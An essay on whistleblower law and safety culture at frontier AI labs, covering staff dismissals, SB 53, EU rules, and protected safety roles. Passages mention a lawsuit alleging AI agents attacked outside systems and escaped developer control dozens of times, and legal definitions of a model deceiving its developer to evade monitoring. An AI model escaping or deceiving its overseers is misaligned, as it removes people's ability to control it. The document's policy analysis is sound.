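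Later that summer, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He blamed the growing influence of the communications and lobbying staff over what the company considered appropriate to publish. This differs from fear of career penalties, because researchers who aren't worried about their jobs may still stop proposing papers they expect to be refused. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, so some of his account was presumably second-hand.

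The claims from October 2026 have the same weakness. The three dismissed researchers said that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", but they have an obvious interest in the dispute. They probably have friends at the company who talk to them, but those friends may be unusually frightened because they were close to people who lost their jobs. NPR obtained an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, and the company said publicly that it did too.

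The memo should reassure some people, but it doesn't remove the main uncertainty for anyone in Korbak's or Balesni's position. According to NPR, Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it had lost trust in him because of how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. A colleague who does similar work now needs to know how much of that contact is too much, and a promise that raising concerns is fine won't tell them.

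No published survey appears to have asked whether OpenAI's staff became less willing to speak up after the dismissals. Simply comparing the number of internal reports before and after would be hard to interpret, for the reason Edmondson found. A lab could learn more by planting a known fault in an unreleased model and seeing whether the people who find it report it.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" shows

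At first glance, the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 seems to be the best evidence against widespread fear. A first-day copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By the dismissed researchers' count, OpenAI's total later reached 394. More than a hundred OpenAI employees signed by name, whereas all four of the then-current employees who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024 did so anonymously.

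But their employers' attitude had also changed, so an OpenAI engineer who signed the petition was agreeing with most of the people who could fire her. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces statements of support for the petition from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

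The petition asks the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, in case the world needs them. It doesn't ask any lab to slow down. thezvi, who supports the petition, thinks its organisers chose mild wording to attract a lot of signatures. Some signatories went further in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might one day be necessary. Neither is known to have suffered for it, so OpenAI's staff can evidently say alarming things about AI in public.

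Unlike the petition, which didn't delay any product, an objection to a particular launch affects colleagues whose bonuses may depend on the release date. An evaluator's case may also rest entirely on confidential evidence, which signatories didn't need. The 394 signatories protect each other, because a company can't easily fire nearly 4% of its staff, but an evaluator who finds a fault may be the only person who understands it, and so may have to object alone. The same person could therefore sign the petition in July without hesitation and later stay silent about a bad test result.

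The signatures do offer weak evidence of some openness, because a company that wanted a fearful, obedient staff probably wouldn't encourage hundreds of them to say publicly that competition is pushing AI too fast. The researchers whose concerns led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence, because they affected a particular launch. How those researchers fare over the next few years would be more informative than either letter.

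Anonymity on the petition is harder to interpret, because almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names even though their own bosses had signed. Some may still have feared their managers, but others may have worried about strangers online or a future employer with different views. One OpenAI signatory, who used an online name, expected some of his followers to dislike his signing. So not every anonymous signature, in 2024 or 2026, should be taken as a sign of fear of the employer.

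### Secrets and trust

A lab could reply that it has to punish some of these people to protect safety. Leaders who expect safety staff to leak will tell them less, so the people who look for hazards will know less about the models. This argument extends Joshua Achiam's point about leaks and trust.

This is a good argument for enforcing confidentiality, and even "A Right to Warn" accepts much of it. The letter agrees that staff should protect trade secrets and should first use an anonymous internal process if the company has set up an adequate one. But the argument only justifies penalties for leaking. It doesn't justify punishing someone who followed the rules, or leaving the rules so unclear that people have to guess. Under Reason's just culture, staff need to know in advance what will be punished, and a company that makes this clear can be quite strict without frightening many people. If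 OpenAI's policies were as clear as it says, publishing the relevant part with the secrets removed would be an easy way to calm its staff.

### Too many alarms

Too many warnings can also be dangerous, because people stop paying attention. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported that 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices needed no action from staff. It had recorded 98 alarm-related incidents over about three and a half years, and 80 of them ended in a death. The common causes included too many alarms.

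It is reasonable to worry that a busy lab will receive more reports than it can investigate. Suppose a manager can properly investigate 10 reports a month and receives 30, of which three are serious. If she picks 10 at random, she will find one serious fault on average. If fear cuts the reports to 10, one of them serious, she can investigate them all and will also find one, so the silence does not reduce the number of serious faults she finds.

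But this only works if she can't tell a good report from a bad one. If she can sort them even roughly, by asking each researcher for a probability and the evidence behind it, she will do better with 30 reports. Fear is also likely to suppress early, uncertain warnings first, since nobody wants to risk a career on a hunch, and those warnings often concern faults that are still easy to fix. Hospitals deal with excessive alarms by adjusting the monitors to sound less often for trivial reasons. A lab can similarly teach its staff what a useful report looks like without making them afraid to write one.

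### Can departures do some good?

A researcher who leaves may warn more people than she could from inside. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted lawmakers' attention, NPR reported, and Robinson reached the readers of a national magazine. The dismissals at OpenAI also led to a letter from Congress and a public statement from the company that it was still committed to outside evaluators. A lab that punishes people for caution may therefore face more scrutiny than one that does not.

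Public warnings are a poor replacement for internal ones. Former employees can describe a lab's habits, but they usually can't publish test results, and their knowledge goes out of date as soon as the lab trains another model. Coxon warned millions of people in a post that the industry was gambling with their lives, but readers couldn't learn from it whether a particular model was ready for release. A person can also resign only once, which leaves the lab with one fewer person who might notice the next fault.

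### Who stays in safety jobs

Penalties can weaken a safety team even if they never silence anybody, because the people most likely to object may leave or never apply. Suppose that on a team of ten, five people would ask for a delay at a 5% chance of serious harm, and the other five only at 30%. If three of the cautious ones leave after a dispute and the lab replaces them with people like the other five, the number who would object to a launch with a 10% risk falls from five to two. Everyone on the team would still say what they think, and a staff survey would probably find that they all feel comfortable doing so.

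Safety staff have left OpenAI in large numbers. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that half of them had gone within several months. The Next Web describes the 2026 departure of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, as part of a series of departures and reorganisations over two years. But nobody has published data on whether those who left were more cautious than those who stayed, and their reasons varied. Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If he is right, many left because they disagreed with him about how to approach safety, and would have gone even if OpenAI had never penalized anyone. Their leaving could still affect the team in much the same way as departures caused by penalties.

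OpenAI might answer that the remaining staff have more influence than their predecessors. After Heidecke left, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told employees that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. Moderately cautious staff who see a model months before release could achieve more than very cautious staff who see it only in the final week. It is too early to know whether the new arrangement works that way.

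Speaking out does not always end a career in the field. Neel Nanda, who signed the letter "A Right to Warn" in 2024, was still at Google two years later, as a staff research scientist. Daniel Ziegler signed it as a former OpenAI employee and now works at Anthropic. But they are only two people, both well known, and most of the other signatories had complained about OpenAI rather than Google or Anthropic.

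Moves like Ziegler's keep cautious people in the industry but may leave them unevenly spread across labs. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI researchers who left over safety. If careful researchers keep moving to the labs that welcome them, those labs will get safer and the others will lose the people most likely to stop a bad launch. That could be better overall if the careful labs also build the most dangerous models, but if a single reckless release anywhere can cause a disaster, it would be better to have at least a few stubborn people at every lab.

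## What the law protects

Whistleblower laws limit American employers' general freedom to dismiss people, but they usually protect only employees who report that the employer has broken the law. No federal statute requires an AI company to test a model before releasing it, so even a reckless release can be legal. A safety researcher who asks for three more weeks of testing is therefore rarely reporting a violation, and these laws usually don't protect them.

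According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help the 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024, because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet".

The size of the gap depends on where a researcher works. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who tell a manager or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. Since 2022, New York's law has also covered substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, whether or not they are illegal. British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's London staff, has long protected reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. Most of the American frontier labs are based in California, so many of their staff had the narrowest protection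 of the three.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, fills part of the gap. Since January 2026 it has protected some warnings about catastrophic danger even if the lab is acting lawfully. It also requires the largest labs to follow their own published safety frameworks, so some broken promises are now violations that staff can report.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that hurts someone or damages property, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An evaluator who finds a fault while testing models for hacking ability almost certainly qualifies, but a product engineer who happens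 to find the same fault probably doesn't and would have to rely on the general law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group, and an official analysis by the California Assembly confirms that contractors lost their protection.

The danger also has to be enormous. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

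- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition doesn't cover much of what AI staff have objected to. Ryan Beiermeister's opposition to ChatGPT's "adult mode" wouldn't have qualified, and neither would a warning that GPT-4o had become too flattering. Devin Kim's fear that Grok could help people make biological weapons probably would have qualified, but xAI fired him in September 2025, before the law took effect.

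It is unclear how likely the disaster has to be. A researcher who sees a 1% chance of a $5 billion cyberattack could reasonably call the danger substantial, since the expected loss is $50 million, but a court might disagree. SB 53 requires only that she have reasonable cause for her belief, even if she turns out to be wrong.

A covered employee can also report that the lab has violated SB 53 itself, even if the violation doesn't threaten mass casualties. Any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI would violate the law if it released a model without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires. A researcher is therefore better protected if she can name the part of the framework the lab has broken than if she only asks for more time.

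SB 53 protects reports that a developer "has violated" the law, but scheduling a release may not itself be a violation. Until the model comes out, a researcher may therefore have to show a catastrophic danger to be protected. The lab can also rewrite its safety framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Where a report can go, and what happens after retaliation

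SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and a good-faith belief is enough to use it. They must send whoever made a report a monthly update and share reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, other than those accused in the report. These intervals suit slow problems better than an upcoming launch. If the release is three weeks away, customers could have the model before the researcher gets her first update.

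If the lab retaliates, SB 53 applies the contributing-factor standard, with its heavier burden on the employer. A judge can grant a temporary injunction, for example to put the researcher back in her job, if there is reasonable cause to believe the lab broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the lab can't suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court can make the lab pay her legal fees.

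SB 53 doesn't mention compensation, though, and its fines of up to $1 million are for breaking its transparency and framework rules, not for retaliation. In Tech Policy Press, Luskin (2025) criticizes the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and expects lawsuits to be long and costly. But SB 53 leaves other California remedies in place, so a dismissed researcher could also sue under older laws that allow damages.

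### SB 53's first year

SB 53's whistleblower terms appear not to have changed in 2026. In July, the legal publisher FindLaw listed the same reportable dangers and the same recipients for reports as the original act. No court is publicly known to have ruled on a retaliation claim under the law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports, which should be the first official indication of whether anyone uses the law.

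In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating another part of SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI disputed this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. That also limits what staff can report, because a vaguer plan contains fewer commitments that a lab could break.

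In mid-November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and similar attacks by its agents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and the case isn't about retaliation. But it illustrates why a regulator might need information from insiders. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. A covered employee who reasonably believed that some of those incidents revealed a catastrophic danger could take the details to Bonta's office under SB 53.

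### The European Union

European law goes further. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff can qualify if they have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true.

The gap in protection for reporting lawful but risky conduct is smaller in Europe because more risky conduct is illegal there. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they pose and protect them from attack, so inadequate monitoring may be a breach. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without technically breaking it, and breaches that are very likely to happen. A researcher can therefore report a planned launch in advance. It is doubtful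 that SB 53 protects such a report unless the danger is catastrophic.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. During the channel's first eight months, the Directive did not yet protect reports about the AI Act, so it covered people who used the channel only if another area of EU law applied.

The burden of proof is also lighter for the employee than in California. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had a justified reason.

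Each member state implements the Directive through its own laws, so procedures and compensation vary. The Directive would help a researcher in a lab's Paris office much more than her colleague in San Francisco. The colleague could send the AI Office the same report, but would probably struggle to sue a Californian employer under French law.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. The state's general whistleblower law still protects staff in New York, and in some ways it is better than SB 53. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a danger to public safety even if the danger doesn't threaten 50 people.

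The main federal proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which senators from both parties introduced on 15 May. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a failure to deal properly with a substantial and specific danger to the public, or a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about spies would fit that last category. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, lists managers, regulators, the Justice Department and Congress among those who could receive a report. Someone who suffered retaliation could take the case to the Labor Department or a federal court.

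Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, that the bill may not cover evaluators whom labs hire to test their models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. An OpenAI researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 might therefore have no federal protection unless the breach was also dangerous enough to qualify.

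Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1792* lists referral to a Senate committee as the bill's latest action. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Newer proposals could weaken protection as well as strengthen it. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its whistleblower terms could lose force along with the rest of the law, depending on the draft's final wording. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Audits could reveal some problems without a whistleblower.

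### Securities law

Since 2011, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has barred anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation. The rule prohibits enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such reports. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

In July 2024 the public learned that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that five senators then asked OpenAI to remove any terms that could penalize people for raising concerns. The company said it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit documents. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, thought the requests wouldn't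 be enough to undo the chilling effect on staff. There is no public sign that the SEC has penalized OpenAI over the agreements.

A warning that a model is dangerous doesn't by itself fall under securities law. It might if the lab had told investors that it monitors all its models and the researcher knew this was false. At a listed company, which Anthropic has been since November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would then protect her even if she told only her supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay, but only if she reported to the SEC before the company retaliated.

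### One dismissal under each law

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests a lab's models for hacking ability. Three weeks before a launch, she finds that the monitoring has missed 30 of the 100 attacks she planted. She tells her manager that the monitoring is inadequate. A week later, she sends her results to the Attorney General. The week after that, she sends them to an outside evaluator without permission, and the lab dismisses her.

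Under SB 53, she is protected from the first conversation with her manager, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the missed attacks could lead to a catastrophe. Just asking for more time might not be enough. The lab could argue that she disclosed nothing because her manager already knew about the problem, but California's Supreme Court rejected that argument under the general law in 2023. The lab might also claim that she was only doing her job, but that would be a strange defence under SB 53, which covers only employees whose jobs include safety.

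The law still protects the researcher when she writes to the Attorney General, but not when she contacts the evaluator. Her earlier reports remain protected, but contacting the evaluator gives the lab a separate reason to dismiss her. The lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the unauthorised disclosure alone.

OpenAI gave an explanation of this kind for the October dismissals. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but an employee who lost her job for helping an evaluator would need legally binding protection.

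The table gives the position under each law, assuming that she works somewhere it applies.

| Law | Telling her manager | Telling a regulator | Telling the evaluator | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably fears a catastrophe or believes the lab has violated SB 53 | Same | Not protected | She shows that her report contributed to the dismissal; the lab must show clearly that it would have dismissed her anyway |
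| California's general law | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab is breaking the law | Same | Not protected | Same as SB 53 |
| New York's general law | Protected if she reasonably fears a substantial and specific danger to the public | Same, but she should normally try to tell the lab first | Not protected | She shows retaliation; the lab can defend itself by showing other grounds |
| EU Directive | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Same | Probably not protected | She shows a report and a harm; the lab must justify its action |
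| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Would protect a report of a substantial and specific danger | Same | Not protected | Similar to SB 53 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Protected if she reasonably suspects fraud against investors | Same, for federal regulators | Not protected | Similar to SB 53 |

The EU entry for the evaluator is uncertain. The Directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act, normally within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But a private message to one evaluator may not count as going public, so she might be better protected if she disclosed the information publicly.

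### Trade secrets, poor performers and slow courts

Most of these laws protect only reports to people inside the company or to the authorities. Companies have good reason to worry that wider protection would shield leaks. If any safety concern justified any disclosure, an employee could give a rival the design of a new model and claim to be raising a safety concern. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. A federal law from 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

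This immunity also depends on a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 protects a researcher from dismissal if she reports a catastrophic but lawful danger, but she is less clearly protected from a trade-secrets lawsuit. Legislators could extend the immunity to every report that SB 53 protects. They could also protect disclosures to evaluators who already have a confidentiality agreement with the lab, which would be much less risky than protecting disclosures to anyone.

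A weak researcher who expects a bad review could report a danger first to protect herself from dismissal, but the lab still wins if it has good evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, such as poor reviews from before the report. SB 53 also allows the lab to dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the report while a temporary injunction is in force.

The cost comes from cases that the lab can't prove. Suppose 100 employees report dangers, and the lab would have dismissed ten of them anyway for poor work. If it can prove this clearly for only six, it has to keep the other four or pay them to leave. That might cost a few million dollars, but the protection would be worth it if it persuaded even one person to report a fault that would have caused a $200 million accident.

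The objection that courts are too slow is harder to answer. Trevor Murray still had no final judgment almost 14 years after UBS fired him. A safety researcher who spent even two years away from frontier models would return to systems she had never tested. Back pay would cover her lost salary but not the research she couldn't do.

SB 53's injunctions are the best available remedy because a judge could reinstate her while the case continues. A court can restore her salary and security badge fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble making a manager consult her or checking whether she gets her usual share of computing power.

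The law can also help people who never sue, if it deters employers from retaliating. Johnson, Schwab and Koval found that injuries fell in states that banned retaliatory firing, and the great majority of workers there presumably never went to court. A lab's lawyers may similarly advise against dismissing a researcher a week after she wrote to the Attorney General. But the lab can follow that advice and still launch on time, because none of these whistleblower laws requires it to hold back a model while someone checks the warning.

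## Protected safety roles and release rules

Whistleblower laws mostly help a researcher after her employer has treated her badly. A lab can act earlier by creating a protected safety role, whose holder can object to or stop a release and can't be fired or given a lower performance rating for doing so. No frontier lab is publicly known to have a role with all the protections described below, but bank risk chiefs, NASA's senior engineers, Europe's data protection officers and the people who certify batches of medicine each have some of them.

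### What the role needs

Anyone with the authority to stop a launch needs job security. Without it, she will probably stop only one launch before the lab fires her. The lab could agree to remove her only for serious misconduct or incompetence, and only if its independent directors approve. A manager could still keep her on but give her dull assignments and poor ratings, so she also needs a reporting line outside product. Nobody responsible for the launch date should decide her pay or her projects.

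With only these two protections, she is safe, but the lab can still ignore her advice. Authority to stop a launch makes the lab wait unless someone more senior overrules her. She can't use that authority well if she can't find out what is wrong with the model, so the role also needs guaranteed access and computing power. A promised share of computing power may not be enough, as OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently discovered. It would be better to block every launch until she has been able to run the full set of tests on the final version, because anyone who denied her computing power would then delay their own release.

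If a protected safety officer's pay depends on launches, she can object to a release without risking her job, but she loses money each time. A flat salary removes the dependence on launch bonuses. Shares are harder to deal with because a delay can lower their price. The lab could pay her in cash instead of shares and have her sell those she already owns on a fixed schedule, starting when she takes the post.

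The last part is a written record of overrides. It can't stop a launch, but without it an executive can overrule her in an informal conversation and later remember it differently. The board also couldn't tell whether the chief executive overrules her once in five years or every month.

### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. More than 700,000 organisations had registered one by 2023. Article 38 entitles the officer to early involvement in data protection issues and to the resources and access the job requires. Article 38(3) bars the employer from telling the officer how to do the job and from dismissing or penalising them for doing it. It also requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management,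 but the GDPR gives the officer no power to stop anything the employer does.

The GDPR forbids only dismissals that result from a data protection officer's work, so a dismissed officer may still have to argue about the employer's real reason. German law removes much of that argument. A company that must have a data protection officer can end the officer's employment only for just cause, meaning something serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. This rule applies even when the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection, and it continues for a year after the officer leaves the role.

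The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the German approach in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a company, had dismissed its data protection officer less than six months after appointing her, saying it was reorganising and would outsource her work. German courts held the dismissal invalid because a reorganisation wasn't just cause, so they didn't have to decide whether she was dismissed because of her work. The EU court allowed member states to require just cause, but not to protect an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or doesn't do the job properly.

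A similar rule at a lab would deal with one of the hardest cases, in which a manager uses a genuine reorganisation to remove someone. It would help less in a case like the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, because a serious breach of confidentiality could well be just cause, though the company would have to prove it.

The European Data Protection Board's *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) has the best evidence on how these officers are treated. It combines surveys by national regulators, with 17,490 responses in total. Depending on the country, between 0% and 4.35% of respondents said that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalised for doing the job. Employers completed 15,108 of the questionnaires, so the true rate may be higher. On average, 61% of organisations said they followed their officer's opinions very well, but only 47% of officers agreed.

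Subtler interference was more common. In the median country, about 14% of respondents said their data protection officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids. Only 35% said the organisation always recorded its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice. Fewer than half of the officers with a budget controlled it themselves, and one regulator warned that officers might soften their criticism for fear of cuts. A ban on dismissal seems to work better than a ban on interference, though it may only be easier for employers to say they have obeyed it.

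### Medicines, banks and spacecraft

The authority to stop a release can itself weaken a safety officer's independence. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU court ruled that a data protection officer may have a conflict of interest if she also decides why and how the company uses data, because she would be checking her own decisions. A question published by the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2022) raised a similar concern, that risk chiefs who chair their bank's credit committee and are personally liable for its lending decisions could no longer judge those decisions independently. A safety officer who approves releases might later find it hard to admit that one was a mistake.

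The medicines industry limits this problem by having the officer apply standards that other people wrote. Under EU law, a drug manufacturer must have a Qualified Person, who certifies that each batch meets the legal requirements and the terms of the drug's licence. The company can't sell a batch without that certificate, so the Qualified Person can stop a release without having to persuade anyone. The Qualified Person also doesn't decide whether the company should market the drug. But the EU directive doesn't give Qualified Persons special protection from dismissal, and one who certifies a batch improperly can be suspended.

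Certification can miss hazards that the required tests don't cover. In 2018, European regulators ordered recalls of valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, after finding a probable carcinogen in the active ingredient from one manufacturer. The contamination probably began when the manufacturing process changed in 2012. Qualified Persons kept certifying batches for years because the routine tests didn't check for that substance. An AI safety officer with a fixed checklist would have the same weakness, and new models probably produce more unexpected problems than blood pressure medicines do.

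EU banking rules protect the person's job more directly. Title VII of the banking directive, *Prudential Supervision*, forbids a bank from removing its head of risk management without prior approval from the board members who supervise management. According to the European Banking Authority, the risk function must also be independent of the operations it checks, take an active part in all material risk decisions and be able to warn those board members directly.

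Some evidence suggests that strong risk functions help. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that large American bank holding companies with stronger, more independent risk management took fewer extreme risks and had fewer bad loans. But this may be because cautious banks are more willing to give risk managers power. The study also didn't test the European rule on removal.

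Paul Moore's case shows that requiring a board to approve a risk officer's removal may give little protection. The British bank HBOS dismissed Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in late 2004. He said this was because he had warned that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS called it a reorganisation, and an inquiry it commissioned from the accountants KPMG rejected his claim. The bank needed rescuing in 2008. A board that relied on such an inquiry would probably have approved his removal, and a rule that covers only the head of risk might not have applied to him.

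NASA added a separate chain of command after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing at launch, and managers hadn't obtained the images of the damage that engineers wanted. The accident investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

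NASA changed the details over the next few years, but the separate line of authority soon had a public test. In June 2006, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor recommended against launching Discovery because foam might break off again. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing and decided not to appeal. Discovery flew safely that July. Scolese later became NASA's acting administrator, and O'Connor kept his post for another five years.

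This is an unusually clear example of managers overruling a safety objection with no visible career penalty for the objectors. However, both men were very senior, and the decision became public almost at once. Griffin also took personal responsibility for it, so nobody could later claim that the two had agreed.

| Post | Power over the activity | Protection from removal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
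| Data protection officer | Advises | No dismissal for doing the job; in Germany, only for just cause | Can't stop anything |
| Qualified Person | No batch is sold without a certificate | Nothing special in the EU directive | Job security |
| Bank's head of risk | Takes part in decisions and warns the board | Board must approve removal | Staff below the top post |
| NASA technical authority | Controls waivers; the administrator can overrule it | Separate chain of command | Final say |

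### Rules that spare people from objecting

A lab can also prevent some career penalties by setting testing time in advance, so that nobody has to ask for a delay. If a rule sets 20 business days of testing, as the EU's code of practice suggests for most major evaluations, an evaluator who uses all 20 isn't delaying the release, because the launch team already planned for them.

Minimum testing periods are crude, because 20 days may be far too long for a small update and too short for a model with new abilities. A minimum also tends to become the normal length, so an evaluator who needs another day must again ask for it as a favour. The lab also has to decide when the period starts. If it retrains the model on day 15, it should restart at least the tests affected by the change.

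An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagrees with an agency decision can file a "differing professional opinion", and the rules forbid retaliation for doing so. The opinion goes to a panel of three, with one member chosen from a list the employee suggests. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides in writing. The employee can appeal the decision and can ask the agency to publish the record.

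Filing an opinion doesn't suspend the decision, however. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The plant kept operating while the agency considered his view, which it rejected more than a year later. An AI lab could release several models in that time. A lab's version would need a deadline of a few days and a rule against launching before the opinion is answered.

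Software companies have a more automatic method, the error budget, which Google's engineers popularised. Developers want to release new features, while the staff who run the service want it to stay up, and each release risks breaking something. The two groups agree in advance how much failure they will accept, so that they don't have to argue about every release.

A target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Suppose a service fails for 30 minutes on 1 June. The team has 13.2 minutes left and can keep releasing. If the service fails for another 15 minutes on 20 June, the team is 1.8 minutes over its budget. Releases then freeze, except for urgent fixes, until 1 July, when the first failure drops out of the 30-day period. Nobody is resented for requesting the freeze, because the rule triggers it automatically. Developers also have a reason to be careful early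 in the month, because a bad release could block the next one.

A lab would need to choose something it can count. The most promising candidates are:

- the share of internal agent activity that its monitors don't cover
- the share of deliberately planted attacks that the monitors miss
- the number of serious alerts that staff don't resolve within the time allowed
- the number of times a model gets out of its test environment.

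The test has to be large enough to distinguish good monitors from poor ones. If releases freeze when monitors miss more than 2% of planted attacks, a test with 100 attacks allows two misses. A good monitor that misses 1% of attacks on average would exceed that limit about 8% of the time by chance, and a poor one that misses 4% would pass about 23% of the time. With 1,000 attacks and a limit of 20 misses, each of these errors would happen in fewer than 1 in 500 tests.

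The staff who want to launch shouldn't write the planted attacks, since they could make them easy. An error budget works for a website, which can be down for 40 minutes a month without much harm, but no sensible lab would accept a few catastrophes a year. A lab's error budget can therefore cover only small, frequent failures that may warn of bigger ones. The acceptable number of times a model helps someone build a biological weapon is zero, and counting such cases would give no warning before the first one.

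### Changing reviews and pay

In August 2024, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's performance review and told managers to consider it in decisions on promotions, pay rises and bonuses. The change came after a US government board blamed avoidable security failures at the company for a Chinese hack of officials' email. Microsoft had already announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security.

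It is hard to tell how well this worked. Microsoft has since reported a great deal of security work, but it also assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the effort, who would have achieved a lot under any review system. In July 2025, hackers still broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, a Microsoft product, after the company's first fix proved incomplete, but that isn't much evidence about the reviews either. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published whether employees who delayed a product for security got better or worse ratings, which a lab considering the idea would most want to know.

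A general safety criterion in performance reviews may mostly reward people for finishing training courses. A lab that wants staff to raise warnings could have reviewers check whether managers responded to them promptly, so that the product team's ratings depend on safety too.

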